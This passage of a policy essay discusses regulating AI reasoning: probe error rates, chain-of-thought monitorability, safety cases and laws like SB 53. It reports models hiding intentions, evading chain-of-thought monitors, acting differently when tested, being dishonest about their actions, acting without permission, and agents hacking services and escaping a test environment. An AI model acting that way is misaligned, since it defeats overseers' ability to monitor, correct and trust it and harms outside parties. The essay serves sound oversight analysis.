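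The billing company can start by recording the probe's readings, which will provide evidence it needs for alerts and halts. Its agents take a million steps a day, so it could collect 30,000 in about 43 minutes, enough in principle to check for a false-positive rate of 0.01%. But the company should spread the sample over several weeks, since steps from the same hour may come from a few similar tasks. Measuring recall will take longer because only one step in 10,000 is out of scope, so a sample of 30,000 would contain about three. The company would have to construct several hundred more out-of-scope cases to find out how many the probe misses.

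## What laws and company policies ask for, and what they could ask for

If the billing company starts recording its probe's readings, it could stop at any time without telling the hospital, unless a law or a binding policy required it to continue. Lawmakers and AI developers have begun to set rules for the most capable models, but most of these rules concern risks, procedures and behaviour, and few depend on a model's reasoning.

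### Laws for frontier AI

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in 2025. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that under the law AI companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check the companies' claims. The law is meant to produce evidence that later laws can build on. It has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315).

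On this account, a company may use probes, read chains of thought or do neither, as long as it manages its risks and discloses how. California still has to settle how much detail companies must put in their published safety frameworks, and this choice matters for rules on reasoning. The hospital would learn almost nothing from "We monitor our agents for misconduct," but it could judge the monitor if the company had to publish the recall and false-positive rate for each kind of misconduct.

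A code of practice for general-purpose AI accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI's practices align with that code and with SB 53. It covers four areas of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and procedures such as model reporting, incident response and advice from outside experts. A probe's readings could serve as evidence about loss of control, but so could tests of behaviour. The framework also relies on legal compute thresholds, which are amounts of computation above which the rules apply. A regulator can use such a threshold without knowing anything about what a model represents.

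Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be sufficiently transparent, but it doesn't name the chain of thought as the way to achieve this, according to *當思考鏈拒絕被閱讀 AI推理追蹤的審計危機與可控性焦慮* (張, 2026), an opinion column published in Taiwan. A company whose model stopped writing readable reasoning could presumably offer another form of explanation.

None of these summaries describes a duty of the form "if a tool detects condition C, then response R follows", but a clause in one of the legal texts or a regulator's later guidance could include one.

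### OpenAI's safety cases

Company policies deal with reasoning more directly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a kind of argument that aviation and nuclear power already use.

A safety case has three parts, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain. The billing company's could run as follows:

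- Claim: the agent will not take an out-of-scope action before a person has approved it.
- Argument: the probe flags such actions, and the software holds every flagged call.
- Evidence: the probe's recall on several hundred labelled cases, and logs of the pauses.

Laying out the case this way shows its gaps. With a recall of 90%, one out-of-scope action in ten would go ahead, which contradicts the claim. The company would have to weaken the claim or add another safeguard. It would also have to renew the evidence after each update, and Lee, Zhu and colleagues note that someone who builds on another firm's model may not control when that model changes.

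They list seven families of evidence, including test results, field data, expert judgement and mechanistic evidence, which comes from inside the model. But they caution that nobody understands the internals of large networks well enough to base a safety argument on them, as engineers do with the parts of an aircraft. A developer can therefore include a probe's error rate in a safety case as a test result, without claiming to explain the model.

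According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to models in use, and the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". Two of the guidelines concern reasoning. The first is that the automated graders that reward a model should not see its chain of thought, because training could otherwise teach the model to hide its intentions there. The second is that developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits above which further work cannot continue.

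The review process is stricter than the word "aspirational" suggests. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes it in detail. A second employee looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them.

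In November the company described Control Room, a system that ties the documents to its computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job that runs agents needs an approved safety case and an identification number. Before the model generates any output, the software checks that the number is still valid. When a monitor decides to stop a job, Control Room cancels the number, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds. In that time, an agent that calls a tool every five seconds could make about seven more calls. If Control Room itself fails, all jobs stop.

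Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) call monitorability a "core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, and OpenAI's account of 18 November describes checking it during training and before deployment. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes how such a safety case could work. A developer would first show that the model can't do anything dangerous without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor can detect any dangerous ability that does depend on the written reasoning.

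The two parts together cover every case, since a dangerous act either needs written reasoning or doesn't. But the first part gets harder to defend as models do more without written reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra can. Once that part fails, the argument fails however well the developer can read the chain of thought, and the developer needs evidence from the model's actions or activations.

### What has decided releases so far

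OpenAI's formal release rules depend on what a model can do. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides.

OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of how it behaved in tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the decision. According to OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Going ahead without permission is close to the fault that worries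 the billing company, and nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI needed a probe to find it.

Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI reported GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The company released it anyway. He adds that monitors with access to both actions and written reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI may have judged that the remaining evidence was enough, but a decline in monitorability, one of the pillars of its safety cases, evidently did not automatically block the release.

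Interpretability has had some part in decisions at Anthropic. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 safety audit of Claude, in which Anthropic analysed the model's activations, as one of the field's more concrete and better-tested applications. But an audit can use activations without the release depending on them, and the citation doesn't show what would have happened if the analysis had found a problem. Google's probes for cyberattacks, described earlier, screen users' requests. They are evidence that Google relies on probes in operation, but not that it uses them to decide whether a model is fit for release.

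### Four kinds of rule

The table lists several rules a legislature could adopt if it wanted to go further. The wordings are invented, and the last three columns show what each rule presupposes.

| Rule | Possible wording | Observable? | Steerable? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose tools | "State which interpretability tools you used before release and how they affected the decision." | No | No | Only the statement, from company records |
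| Preserve monitorability | "Do not release a model that is harder to monitor than its predecessor unless you show what replaces the lost evidence." | An overall monitorability score, not one particular property | No | Yes, outsiders must be able to repeat the tests |
| Report error rates | "For each property you monitor, report recall and false alarms at the threshold in use." | No, the report shows whether the property is observable | No | Yes, with test cases the company hasn't seen |
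| Act on readings | "Pause the agent when the probe's score exceeds the threshold." | Yes | Only if the response is to steer | Yes |

A disclosure rule can take effect immediately because a company that uses no interpretability tools can comply by saying so. OpenAI already tells the public that its internal monitoring begins with activation probes. But companies can disclose that they use a tool without disclosing how well it works.

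Requiring companies to report error rates would fill that gap without requiring the tools to be good. A company whose deception probe was barely better than chance would comply by publishing that result. Some of what companies would need to report monitorability already exists. OpenAI has released test data and code so that other developers can measure their own models, and it has added results to the system cards of its older models, back to o3. Outsiders can't rerun some of the tests because they rely on private data. The larger problem is that a company could choose easy test cases, so a regulator or auditor would have to supply some of the cases.

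A rule that forces companies to act on probe readings assumes the most about what the tools can do, and it creates awkward incentives. Each alert would force the company to halt a job. The company could reduce the number of halts without making the agent any safer, by raising the alert threshold or by retraining the agent until the probe stopped triggering alerts. A company with no probe would have no readings to act on, so the rule would give companies a reason not to use one unless the law also required it. If the law required a particular probe, it would have to specify the concept, the model version and the threshold, all of which would soon be out of date.

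### The case for protecting monitorability now

O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that capability gains must not make AI harder to scrutinize. They begin with incidents from 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, in May, attacked the software service RubyGems. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini escaped from a test environment and hacked several companies.

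The strength of this position is that monitorability may be hard to recover. Investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out what happened at Hugging Face. If developers build their next models and products around reasoning that nobody can read, a later law would have to make them undo years of work. Developers are under commercial pressure to build this way. 張 mentions a design from October, HybridAgent, that keeps tool calls in text but moves the reasoning into latent space, which reportedly cuts the cost of that reasoning to about 27–37% of the usual level. A developer that gave up these savings on its own would be at a disadvantage, but a law would bind its competitors too.

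Voluntary norms have not prevented the decline in monitorability. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended not training chains of thought to "look nice", "all else equal". That condition is seldom met, because the options usually differ in cost and performance. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra no more than ten months after the Forum's recommendation.

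The difficulty is to say what the law should forbid. Wang, Low and colleagues studied what makes OpenAI's models harder to monitor, using two imperfect measures: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Some changes in architecture improved reasoning without text. So did lower perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n\right),$$

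where *p*<sub>n</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gives every correct token a probability of one eighth, its perplexity is 8. If it improves to one quarter, its perplexity falls to 4. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

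Developers aim for lower perplexity when they first train a model on text. A ban on one architecture would therefore leave an important cause in place, and a strict minimum for monitorability could become a limit on how capable a model may be. Some people would welcome such a limit, and OpenAI itself has proposed that developers agree on limits that rise only as safeguards improve, with monitorability as the first check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org. The proposal leaves open where the threshold would lie and how a model would pass.

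A rule that a new model must be no less monitorable than the old one needs careful statistics, as a minimum score does. Suppose the two models are equally monitorable, and a regulator compares them on 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a decline by luck. The chance that at least one test shows a decline is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. The regulator would have to decide in advance how to combine the tests and how large a decline counts.

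A law that required readable reasoning could also damage the transparency it was meant to protect. Developers could comply by training models to write clear, pleasant explanations, which would pass inspection but reveal less. The Frontier Model Forum advises against this kind of training.

A narrower rule against rewarding or penalising the chain of thought during training would avoid most of these problems, though it would remove only one cause of the decline. An auditor can check compliance in the training code, and OpenAI already recommends the practice. The rule would have to allow for accidents, since OpenAI has graded chains of thought by mistake. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's evidence that those mistakes had done little harm and mostly agreed with the company's analysis (*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*). Requiring developers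 to report such accidents and let outsiders review the evidence would be more useful than fining them for each one, because developers would have less reason to hide accidents.

### The case for gathering evidence first

Singer and colleagues write that AI changes so fast that an early law may entrench something that doesn't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They favor the approach behind SB 53, which is gathering evidence first and leaving stricter laws for later.

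Interpretability offers examples of the first danger. A law in 2025 could reasonably have required developers to monitor their models' chains of thought, but by late 2026 they would have been required to rely on evidence that was becoming less reliable. A law that required sparse autoencoders would have favoured a method that simple probes often match or beat at detecting known concepts. Companies would have kept paying for the required method, perhaps instead of a better one, and customers would have assumed that models that complied with the law were safe.

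Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring a result instead of a method. The statute could require a company to publish the error rates of whatever monitor it uses, and a technical standard could list the current tests. A standards body can revise that list much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up such a body by early 2027. But if it wrote the tests for its founders' models, outsiders would have good reason to want their own experts involved.

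Gathering evidence first has a weakness peculiar to this subject, because the evidence may be disappearing. A regulator could spend three years studying chains of thought, only to find that monitoring them no longer works. So this approach makes most sense if companies start measuring monitorability now, use the same method for every model, and keep even embarrassing results.

A rule on reasoning also depends on real powers to verify compliance. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Apollo will assess, among other things, whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will examine models'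 internals during training runs. A rule on reasoning would raise similar questions.

Access by agreement has limits. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz considers the partners credible but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. A law could give a government assessor that task without the company's agreement.

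### The case for developing interpretability before requiring it

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, compares the aim of interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) to a brain scan that would find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He thought such scans would probably become an important part of testing the most capable models, but he opposed requiring them by law at that stage because it wasn't clear what companies should be required to do.

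He wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which ones behaved more responsibly. He also called for more research in companies and universities, and for controls on chip exports to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of a year or two in which to work on interpretability.

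The main problem with this position is timing, as Amodei acknowledged. He expected interpretability to become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, but thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both estimates were right, the systems would arrive years before reliable tools to inspect them. Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Probes have since gone into production for some narrow purposes, but the deception results described earlier fall far short of that goal.

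His main objection to a mandate is also weaker than it was. A law could require a developer that monitors requests for help with weapons to measure the monitor's errors on cases an auditor chooses, because experts can define and label such requests. The law would require the test but let the developer choose a probe or another tool. A law still couldn't sensibly order a general scan for deception.

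Amodei's company, Anthropic, also has an interest in the outcome. He wrote that it would try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, and a law that made companies compare their interpretability work in public would probably make the one that had invested most look best. Disclosure can still be a good idea, but this is a reason to ask for error rates as well as descriptions. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, which goes beyond disclosure.

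### The case for regulating actions and outcomes

Someone could conclude from the limits of probes that the law should leave reasoning alone. 張 reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, takes a similar view. Nadella regards a transparent chain of thought as an important but insufficient basis for governance, and favours outside controls and audits. He thinks the most trustworthy system is one that can run safely even when nobody fully trusts the model inside it.

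A good deal of evidence supports this position. Courts and regulators know how to deal with actions, which leave records that can be read without interpreting a vector. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general cited the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. OpenAI also bases its release decisions largely on behaviour. It describes three ways of measuring alignment: fixed tests, observation of models at work, and AI agents that try to provoke misconduct. For the billing company, the easiest protection is to remove the customer database's password from the configuration file, so that the agent can't log in with it, whatever its internal states represent.

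Tests of behaviour can mislead because a model may act differently, and not always better, when it recognises a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The tests were therefore useful for comparing models but unreliable for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

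Rules on actions also can't distinguish a backup from a theft that uses the same command, and they may apply too late. Outside controls handle many of these cases by making the action impossible, but they can't do that where the agent needs the dangerous permission for its ordinary work. If the billing agent had to log in to the customer database every night to issue invoices, the company couldn't simply remove the password, though it could limit which tables the agent may read and how many records it may copy. Within those limits, only the agent's purpose would distinguish a permitted query from a forbidden one, so the hospital would have a reason to ask for a monitor that checks more than actions, and for the monitor's error rates.
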